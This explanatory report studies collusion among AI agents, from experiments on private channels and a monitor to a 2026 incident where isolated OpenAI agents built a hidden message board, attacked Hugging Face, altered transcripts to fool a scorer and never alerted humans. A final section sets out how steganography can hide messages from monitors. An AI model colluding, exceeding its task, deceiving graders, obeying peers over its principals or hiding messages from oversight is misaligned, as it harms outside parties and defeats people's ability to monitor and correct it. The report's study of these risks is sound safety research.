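If x* is the best set of choices and x is the set the agents made, the regret is

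F(x*) − F(x)

For example, if the best division of tasks scores 20 and the agents reach 17, the regret is 3. When the best outcome is unknown, the researchers can compare the agents' score with what the same agents achieve without collusion.

Honest agents also make poor choices, so a high regret isn't enough to tell whether anyone benefited. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average of this missed reward among the other agents minus the average among the suspected colluders, called the coalition. If outsiders each missed 4 points and coalition members each missed 1, the advantage is 3.

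The researchers also had GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, it agreed with human raters about as well as one human rater agreed with the others, though the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences.

### What a private channel changed

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models for what they call "unprompted" collusion. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, then compared each model's runs with runs that had only a public channel.

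Eleven of the 19 models showed a higher coalition advantage with the private channel. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect. Across all models, the advantage rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment found no reliable effect on what the agents did. Their messages did change, with the average collusion rating rising by 0.51 points (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

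Some of this talk may have been ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent told its partner which task it wanted and suggested that they avoid duplicates, which also helps the rest of the group. The pair also had more room to communicate than the other agents, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of secrecy. Giving two agents an extra channel that everyone can read would help separate the two effects.

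GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. The researchers reran it 50 times because it had shown a large effect, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Because they chose the model for its earlier result, this second positive result is less convincing than it would be for a model chosen in advance. Larger models tended to show less collusion in their actions than smaller ones.

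Instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point in 15. Without the instruction, the rating rose that much in only two models.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

Some agents made plans to collude when instructed to, but then chose actions that didn't benefit them. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Agents based on Kimi-K2-Instruct discussed collusion but did not take the better options available to them. They gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else.

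The coalition gained a larger advantage when its agents were simply asked to maximise its reward than when prompts encouraged deception and manipulation. A coalition can also gain an advantage while its messages look innocent. Across models, changes in messages did not correlate significantly with changes in actions, so neither is a good proxy for the other.

In a separate test, an AI monitor read the private channel and posted any plan to favour the coalition on the public board. This reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. The monitor had an easier job than Tirole's supervisor because it had no stake in the outcome and the agents wrote their plans in plain language. Still, the test shows that exposing a plan can stop agents from benefiting from it.

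### Roles, persuasion and topology

A coalition's power depended on its members' jobs. In the hospital environment, one agent controlled the movement of scarce supplies between hospitals, and coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to influence the outcome. Coalitions that included the supply agent could usually serve their own interests while the hospitals' overall results stayed close to normal, so a principal who looked only at those results would probably have missed the collusion. When the researchers told such coalitions to cause damage at their own expense, regret reached 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for their more self-interested plans.

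Coalitions could also try to persuade outsiders by presenting a poor choice as helpful, claiming authority, or offering a favour in return. Nakamura and colleagues tested these tactics on the software tasks in nine combinations of three models and three topologies. Presenting a poor choice as helpful and claiming authority each reduced the coalition's own missed reward in five combinations, and offering a favour did so in three. In the worst cases, claiming authority and offering favours multiplied the coalition's missed reward by more than 2.6, because its members ended up claiming the same task.

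Nakamura and colleagues consider false helpfulness the most consistent tactic. It worked for all three models when messages passed through a central agent, and in other setups it backfired less badly than the other tactics. The differences between tactics are uncertain, however, because each combination was run only five times.

In the meeting environment, colluding agents repeated a false claim that one participant was away all week. In most topologies, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, though the group's overall schedule often suffered less. When each colluder lied about a different person, fewer agents believed the claims but the schedule suffered more. In fully connected groups and groups with a hub, agents often rejected these lies because they could check them with a nearby agent.

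These results come from short tasks with a single final decision, mostly among copies of one model. The researchers knew which agents might collude, but a company usually would not. The tasks also leave out the long relationships that, according to Tirole, help people stick to secret bargains.

### What a company's simulations can show

Longer simulations allow such relationships to develop, but their results are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, reported eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions and escape the limits placed on them.

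The agents reportedly also developed a shared slang. They may not have been trying to hide anything, since people who work together often invent short names for things, but even innocent slang makes agents harder to monitor. A researcher could test for concealment by checking whether agents use the slang more when they believe someone is watching, and whether they explain it honestly when asked.

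A simulation can show that agents are able to collude under particular conditions, but not how often they do so in real work, because its designers choose the restrictions, the opportunities to evade them and the rewards. Eight runs are also too few to estimate a rate reliably. To show that acting in a group made a difference, researchers would need to test how often single agents break the same restrictions.

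*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's page for its simulation platform, advertises "verified, governed AI agents", so the company has a commercial interest in evidence that agents need better controls. Its findings may still be correct, but this interest makes it more valuable for the company to publish the full logs and for an independent group to repeat the work.

An earlier set of Emergence AI simulations bears on Drexler's argument for diversity. Euronews (2026) reported in May that a simulated world with several models had 352 crimes, and that the count stopped rising after seven agents had died. The researchers called this result intermediate and suggested that mixing models could partly reduce the extreme outcomes that every model except Claude produced. They also warned that an agent's safety may depend on the agents around it. Mixing models could therefore make the best one less safe.

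### A secret in exchange for help

In November 2026, the AI Alignment Foundation published a test of whether agents would give up a secret to other agents that offered help. The secret was a token, a string of characters that can grant access to a system. On an ordinary help board, agents posted the token in 2% of 43 trials. When other agents asked for information in return, they posted it in 15% of 181 trials.

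The first figure amounts to one leak, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. The second amounts to about 27 leaks. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the trials were independent. But the result is preliminary, and because it varies by model, a different mix of models in the two conditions could explain part of the gap.

The models that gave up secret keys were cheap ones, according to *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026), so stronger models may behave differently. The same article reports that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told they would be replaced if they failed. Pressure to finish a task can therefore make an agent break rules even when no other agent offers it anything.

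The exchange resembles a hidden transfer in Tirole's model. The agent gets help with its task, the other agents get information, and the principal is worse off. An agent may leak the token just to get its work done, so the exchange doesn't require a shared plan to harm the principal.

### Conditions that recur

The evidence is strongest that agents work together against the people they serve when they have something to gain. In the token test, requests for an exchange increased leaks. Nakamura and colleagues found that a goal of maximising the pair's reward had a clearer effect than a private channel alone. A private channel seems to do more to help agents pursue a goal they already have than to give them a new one.

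Whether agents collude also depends on whether one of them controls something the others need, as the agent in charge of hospital supplies did. It depends too on how likely it is that someone will expose the plan and that others will act on the warning. The monitor in the software tasks made collusion much less profitable, whereas no one was actively reading the DeepMind agents' reports of cheating.

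It is less certain whether similarity between agents and repeated contact make collusion more likely. Tirole and Drexler both give reasons to expect that repeated contact helps collusion, but the single-decision tasks could not test this. Copies of one model may collude more easily because they can predict each other, yet groups of sellers using different models sometimes kept prices as high as groups using the same model. An experiment that varied both similarity and repeated contact, while keeping the task and rewards the same, would show how much protection a company gets from using different models or replacing its reviewers often.

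## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents found one another in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They were taking a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were impossible, and they used the channel to look for ways to cheat. Without any human telling them to, about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

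OpenAI and an outside team both published reports on 26 August. The outside team consisted of two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team studied a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents wrote and did.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

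Some of the weaknesses can't be used to retrieve the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

All the sandboxes could install software from the same package server. Agents that were stuck searched the server for a way to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents' downloads. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task decided the task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

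### How information and roles spread

By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR sorted about 63,000 of the messages by content. The agents shared information or ideas in 59% of them, asked for something in 30% and reported results in 11%.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

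This false belief led to most of what followed. It came from a credible source, and the agents couldn't easily test it, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't report its score afterwards. Another false claim, one agent's prediction of when the test system would next restart, didn't last because other agents soon saw that it was wrong.

About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger reasoning budget. This agent became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

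The agents also developed rules for working together. They could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or "VETO" to block a plan. These rules often worked, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. Some conventions spread by imitation. Two agents separately created a personal mailbox. Nobody wrote to the first, but other agents used the second and later copied the idea.

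After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures, though one acted on a signed message without checking it.

METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. However, Anderson reports that in an Anthropic experiment, coordinated groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents did for the same amount of generated text. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, where agents can act in parallel before the defenders respond. The board also kept discoveries available after the agents that made them had stopped running.

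### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator told certain agents to recruit volunteers, especially from among agents with little budget left. Recruiters also pressed agents to volunteer if they had already seen their flag through the shortcut. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to disqualify them.

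One recruiter argued that the information from an experiment would "save hundreds" of others. Another volunteer still had a very large budget and hesitated, but gave in after its peers urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." At least one volunteer's run ended immediately after its experiment, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

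By contrast, an agent called 49903 cancelled its own experiment. It had proposed a way to learn about the scorer, and several other agents tried it at their own risk. When its turn came, 49903 estimated that a more ambitious version had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness that exposed data from the company's servers. Another agent confirmed it and shared the result.

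Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack, but over 90% of the 533 agents active during this period quickly joined. By that afternoon, the agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI counted 41 affected production workers, which process users' datasets, and four private code repositories that agents downloaded.

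Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The figure of over 90% shows how readily agents that had already started to misbehave took up a larger and more harmful plan. It doesn't mean that nine in ten ordinary agents would join such an attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them, or at most about 6%, used the board. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

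### Why agents joined, and why some declined

METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or infrastructure for wider use | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
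| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Get the target software reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrects the early belief that the agents wanted the test's answers, but OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main motive. The two accounts are partly compatible, because most of the 100 agents were labeled as wanting both to learn about the scorer and to find solutions or records. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. METR's team did not have time to check these labels closely.

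The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, but it resumed after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

A few agents declined to take part. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes others that left the board, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but kept using the stolen credentials.

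Deference to other agents sometimes prevented harm. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, from an account the group had broken into, and request access. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

No agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead.

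Agents also researched ways to alter their own records so the automated scorer would see what looked like a legitimate solution. About 7% of the transcripts METR's team examined had been altered in places. All the alterations the team found were small tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the scorer and very rarely about deceiving people.

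OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That claim is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the outside team's copies came from a different record.

### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

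OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The team's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, but METR could publish only 30 and had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, information that could help explain why the agents cooperated. The team acknowledges that it considered how to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators when making some decisions about wording and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

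The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The team saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but could not rule it out. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motives, which required more judgement.

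OpenAI had also run the agents without the instructions, safety filters and monitors it uses in its products, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely. It also reports that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Still, the incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way.

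### The earlier message boards

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice to a training run on 12 May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. The agent left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By 26 May, they had used shared information to gain unauthorised internet access.

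According to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by two OpenAI employees, agents running on different models and taking different tests shared this board. One speaker said the agents thought helping the group could save them all time.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

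OpenAI had trained the internal model while the earlier board existed, so deleting the messages could not remove what the model had already learned. PHASEONE10841 also seems to have reached the idea without help from other agents. Some had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

### Why did the agents cooperate?

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of multi-agent training. It trains some agents to divide up a task and exchange messages through an official tool, and agents without the tool may have learned to look for a substitute. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This suggests the behaviour developed during training, but other kinds of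 cheating also increased, so it doesn't show that multi-agent training was the cause.

Training may also have taught agents to obey one another. Anderson reports that subagent training, in which agents work under another agent's direction, plays an important role at OpenAI. An agent trained this way might treat any confident assignment as a legitimate order. OpenAI says only that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

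A July 2026 study, described in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, gives this explanation some indirect support. Researchers had language models play roles such as manager and employee. Models in the junior roles gave in to persuasion more easily and carried out unsafe requests more often. So a model's apparent rank can affect what it agrees to do, but the researchers did not test whether training as a subordinate has a lasting effect.

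Agents may have given up their own chance of success partly because of how they were trained, not only out of deference. *Reward sacrifice generalizes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had trained groups of agents on a shared reward. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving their own task, and one can give up its chance to run an experiment that would raise the others' chances to 20%. The expected number of solved tasks then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent that gives up its chance loses if it is rewarded only for its own task, but gains if it is rewarded for every task the group solves. An agent trained on the shared reward might keep making such sacrifices, even in a test that scores it individually.

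The post infers this from the agents' behaviour and from OpenAI's use of team rewards in older game-playing systems, without knowing how OpenAI trained this model. A reply to the post proposes that the agents had simply learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings. If so, their sacrifices should depend on how hard recruiters pushed, whereas agents that had learned to value the group's reward should make sacrifices based on how much they expected the group to benefit.

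Several agents ran early experiments without being recruited, and agent 49903 weighed the benefit against the risk, but many later volunteers gave in to pressure.

Some agents also had little to lose by helping, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said in an interview cited in the post that some agents helped the group after solving their own tasks legitimately. Some agents may have helped in the hope of a returned favour, but that would not explain why an agent helped when its run was about to end.

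The impossible tasks, long runs and shared server explain how the agents met, but not why they obeyed or made sacrifices for strangers. The most plausible explanation for that behavior is some effect of multi-agent training, but the public evidence can't show whether the agents learned obedience, concern for the group's reward, or both.

### A similar case with Mythos 5

Agents from another developer also cooperated without permission that month. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, which involved seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

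In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

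As at OpenAI, AISI's agents faced a hard task with some safeguards switched off, and used an ordinary service to contact others that were meant to work independently. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they cooperated on a far smaller scale, with no sign of a coordinator or of hundreds of agents dividing up work. Impossible tasks also explain less of the misbehaviour. Errors in the instructions made some agents believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

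AISI warns that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't be sure whether the agents knew they were affecting real people. The case still shows that models other than OpenAI's can also cooperate without authorisation. Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed.

### A secret channel that anyone could read

A covert channel is a route for information that either was not intended for communication or hides the fact that information is passing. OpenAI's package server was a covert channel only in the first sense. The agents wrote in abbreviated English that anyone with access to the server could read. They packed files into standard formats for sending, and METR could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. The agents on GitHub posted in public, and neither group needed steganography to communicate.

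A monitor that searched the server for messages between agents could therefore have found the board without a special test for hidden content. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) similarly quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". But someone also has to act on what a monitor finds, and OpenAI's security staff had let a test continue in June after they learned of the earlier board. By July the agents were sending about 10 messages and files a minute, too many for a person to follow without software.

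The agents had little reason to disguise their messages, because nobody was reading them. Their use of plain English therefore doesn't show that they couldn't hide messages, or that they would have been as open if they had known a monitor was watching.

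## How well can a secret message hide in ordinary text?

A secret message can be hidden in ordinary text so well that no test of the text would reveal it. Mathematicians have proved this for a sender and receiver who share a secret, know exactly how ordinary text varies, and can rely on the text arriving unchanged. It is much less certain that AI agents could meet these conditions in practice.

### The prisoners' problem and the confinement problem

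Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They can exchange messages, but the warden reads each one and will put them both in solitary confinement if any looks like a code. They need to hide the plan in messages that seem harmless. Simmons (1984) posed this puzzle in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*.

The original example concerned messages with extra bits that prove who sent them. As Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the sender can use some of these bits to carry a secret without changing the message the warden sees, but this makes the message easier to forge. If eight of 20 such bits carry a secret, only 12 remain as proof, and a forger's chance of guessing them rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096.

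Ten years before Simmons, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure it leaks nothing to its owner. Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. The program may write to storage that its owner can read. It may use a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. Or it may use what Lampson called a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Security researchers now usually call storage leaks covert channels too, and OpenAI's package server was a covert channel of this kind.

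Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson considered it impractical. A customer could instead dictate everything the program can vary, or accept some leakage and limit the amount. For example, a strict format for bills might reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Lampson also noted that customers can notice a malfunctioning program from its wrong results, but usually see no sign that a program is leaking.

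### Encrypted, hidden or just hard to read

Suppose the coder working on the payment page wants to tell the reviewer to approve it without checking it. If the coder encrypts the request, a monitor sees scrambled characters, so it can detect the message but can't read it. If the coder uses steganography, the monitor sees a normal remark about the code. If the coder uses a covert channel of Lampson's kind, there may be no text to read. A sender can also encrypt a message and then hide the result.

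A hidden message is different from reasoning that is merely hard to read. Without hiding anything, a model may write its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, in fragments and odd abbreviations that a monitor may fail to follow. A complete explanation of the shorthand would recover everything the text means. But someone could correctly explain every word of a text that contains a hidden message and still miss the message.

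### How much evidence a hidden message leaves

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses: the text is ordinary, or it carries a secret. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an honest writer produces the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide produces it. The relative entropy between the two is

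D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The logarithm measures how strongly one text favours the honest explanation. It is 1 bit if the text is twice as likely to come from an honest writer, and negative if the text points the other way. Relative entropy is the average of this evidence over honest texts. It is zero only if both writers produce every text equally often.

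Cachin calls a hiding method ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. This limits every possible test, however clever. If a monitor wrongly flags a share α of honest texts and misses a share β of texts with hidden messages, then

α·log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α)·log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε

The table applies this to a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest texts.

| ε for the whole text, in bits | Smallest possible share of hidden messages missed |
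|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 | 40% |

In the first row, the monitor flags 5% of honest texts and 5% of texts with secrets, so it does no better than flagging texts at random.

### "Begin" or "start"

Suppose that honest writers choose "begin" 80% of the time and "start" 20% of the time when either word would do. A sender who uses these choices to carry random-looking bits picks each word half the time. The relative entropy per choice is

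0.8·log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.278 bits

If the choices are independent, the evidence adds up, so 20 choices give 5.56 bits. According to Stein's lemma, if the monitor keeps its false-alarm rate fixed, its miss rate eventually shrinks at about the same pace as 2^(−total evidence in bits). For 20 choices, that is 2^(−5.56), or about 2%.

Stein's lemma describes what happens in long texts, so it may be inaccurate for only 20 choices. These are the exact error rates for a monitor that only counts how often "start" appears.

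| Monitor flags a text if "start" appears | Honest writers flagged | Hidden messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 times in 20 | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| At least 7 times in 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| At least 8 times in 20 | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The monitor can therefore reach a 2% miss rate after 20 choices, but only by accusing about one honest writer in five. After 100 choices, if it flags texts with at least 35 uses of "start", it misses fewer than one hidden message in 1,000 and accuses fewer than one honest writer in 1,000.

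A more careful sender keeps to 80% "begin" and 20% "start", so a monitor counting the words finds nothing unusual, but the hidden message has to be shorter. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the number of hidden bits per symbol can approach the entropy of the cover text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. In this example, that limit is 0.722 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for the careless sender. A hundred such choices could carry at most 72 bits, enough for nine characters of ordinary computer text. The limit is lower for more predictable text, such as a form with fixed answers. If honest writers chose "begin" 99% of the time, it would drop to 0.08 bits per choice.

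A sender can match the normal frequency of each word and still be detected if its choices form a pattern. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, with two messages that each contain one of two equally likely values. Honest senders choose the values independently, so the messages agree half the time. If a sender's messages always agree, each looks normal alone, but a monitor that reads both can notice that they agree too often. Perfect security requires every possible conversation to be as likely as it would be from an honest sender.

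### Proofs of undetectable hiding

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that messages can be hidden undetectably from a warden with limited computing power, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate easily but can't feasibly reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. In the proof, the warden may collect as many samples of honest text as it likes. It then receives either more honest text or text with hidden messages, and must guess which. Its advantage over random guessing becomes negligible as the shared key gets longer, because any warden that guessed well could also break the cryptography behind the hiding method.

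The text must also be unpredictable enough that every version of a passage has a probability below 50%. A single choice between "begin" and "start" is too predictable, because "begin" has a probability of 80%. Four such choices are enough, because the most likely version of the passage then has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%.

Hopper and colleagues also argued that secure steganography can exist only if one-way functions do. But *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) shows that it does not necessarily require them. So some hidden messages might escape detection even if one-way functions were proved not to exist.

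In 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if a coupling induces it, as restated in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024). Perfect security holds no matter how much computing power the monitor has. A coupling is a joint probability distribution that pairs secret messages with cover texts and leaves the overall probability of each message and each text unchanged. The method that conveys the most information corresponds to the coupling with the lowest entropy.

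Finding that coupling exactly is computationally hard in general, but Pandey and colleagues note that fast approximations come within one bit of it. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) reports that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested their approach on the outputs of two generative models that are now old, the language model GPT-2 and the audio model WaveRNN.

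The two results rest on different assumptions.

| | Hopper and colleagues | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's computing power | Limited | Unlimited |
| Shared secret | A key | A key |
| Knowledge of ordinary text | Unlimited fresh samples | Exact probabilities |
| Changes to the text on its way | None | None |
| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist | None |

Hopper and colleagues call the need for perfect samples the weakest point of their methods. The sender must be able to draw independent samples and to return to the same point in a conversation and draw again. That may be impossible if the samples come from a person. The later journal version, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, lists the ability to sample ordinary text as a necessary condition for secure steganography.

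Whether a hidden message survives also depends on how much the warden changes the text. A warden who replaces every message with a fresh one of the same kind destroys whatever was hidden in it. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random to destroy possible hidden messages. But Hopper and colleagues also proved that a hidden message can survive a warden who makes only limited changes. They considered their most general method for surviving such changes impractical and presented it as a proof that such hiding is possible. Whether paraphrasing changes a text enough to destroy a hidden message has to be tested experimentally.

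### Agents that start without a shared secret

In the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Schroeder de Witt (2023) assumes that Alice and Bob exchanged a secret key before they went to prison, since they had committed a crime together. Two agents from different companies may not have had an earlier chance to exchange a key.

A shared secret matters because the monitor may know the hiding method. If the method alone is enough to recover the message, the monitor can recover it too, and finding a meaningful sentence would expose the sender. *Public-Key Steganography* (2004) explains that without a shared secret, a meaningful message cannot be hidden from a monitor with unlimited computing power.

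The same paper proves that strangers can still hide messages from a monitor with limited computing power, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The receiver publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. It also proves that two parties can agree on a shared secret without being noticed by a monitor that reads everything they write. The protection is weaker than Cachin's perfect security, because a monitor that could break the cryptography could also find the messages.

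*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* concludes that perfect security needs no shared secret, which seems to contradict the impossibility result. That conclusion may hold for the step that hides the message, but the sender still needs a shared key to encrypt the message first. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, which uses a similar model, explains that researchers commonly treat the hidden message as a string of random bits because they assume the sender has already encrypted it with a key that only the receiver shares. A monitor that recovers random bits learns nothing, because ordinary text would yield random bits as well.

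A newer theorem by Pandey and colleagues covers a sender that leaks a fact it already holds, without needing a key or encryption. In their example, one agent reads an incident report and tells another which of 16 teams should handle it. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the task doesn't require, and both answers are equally likely. Two possible senders always name the right team, and for each team they send the same messages at the same rates. One reveals nothing about the private fact, while the other lets anyone who knows the method recover it every time.

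The monitor could apply that method too, but it would get "yes" and "no" equally often from either sender, and without access to the reports it couldn't tell whether the answers were true. The theorem assumes that the task leaves the sender some choice of message, and that the sender can make this choice depend on the private fact in any way. But the receiver could not get a detailed attack plan from an arbitrary yes or no unless the two agents had agreed on what each answer meant.

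### What reading the text can establish

A monitor that only reads messages can catch a careless sender, but agents may still be passing secrets when it finds nothing. If the sender's messages match ordinary text perfectly, a better monitor won't help, because the text contains no evidence of a secret.

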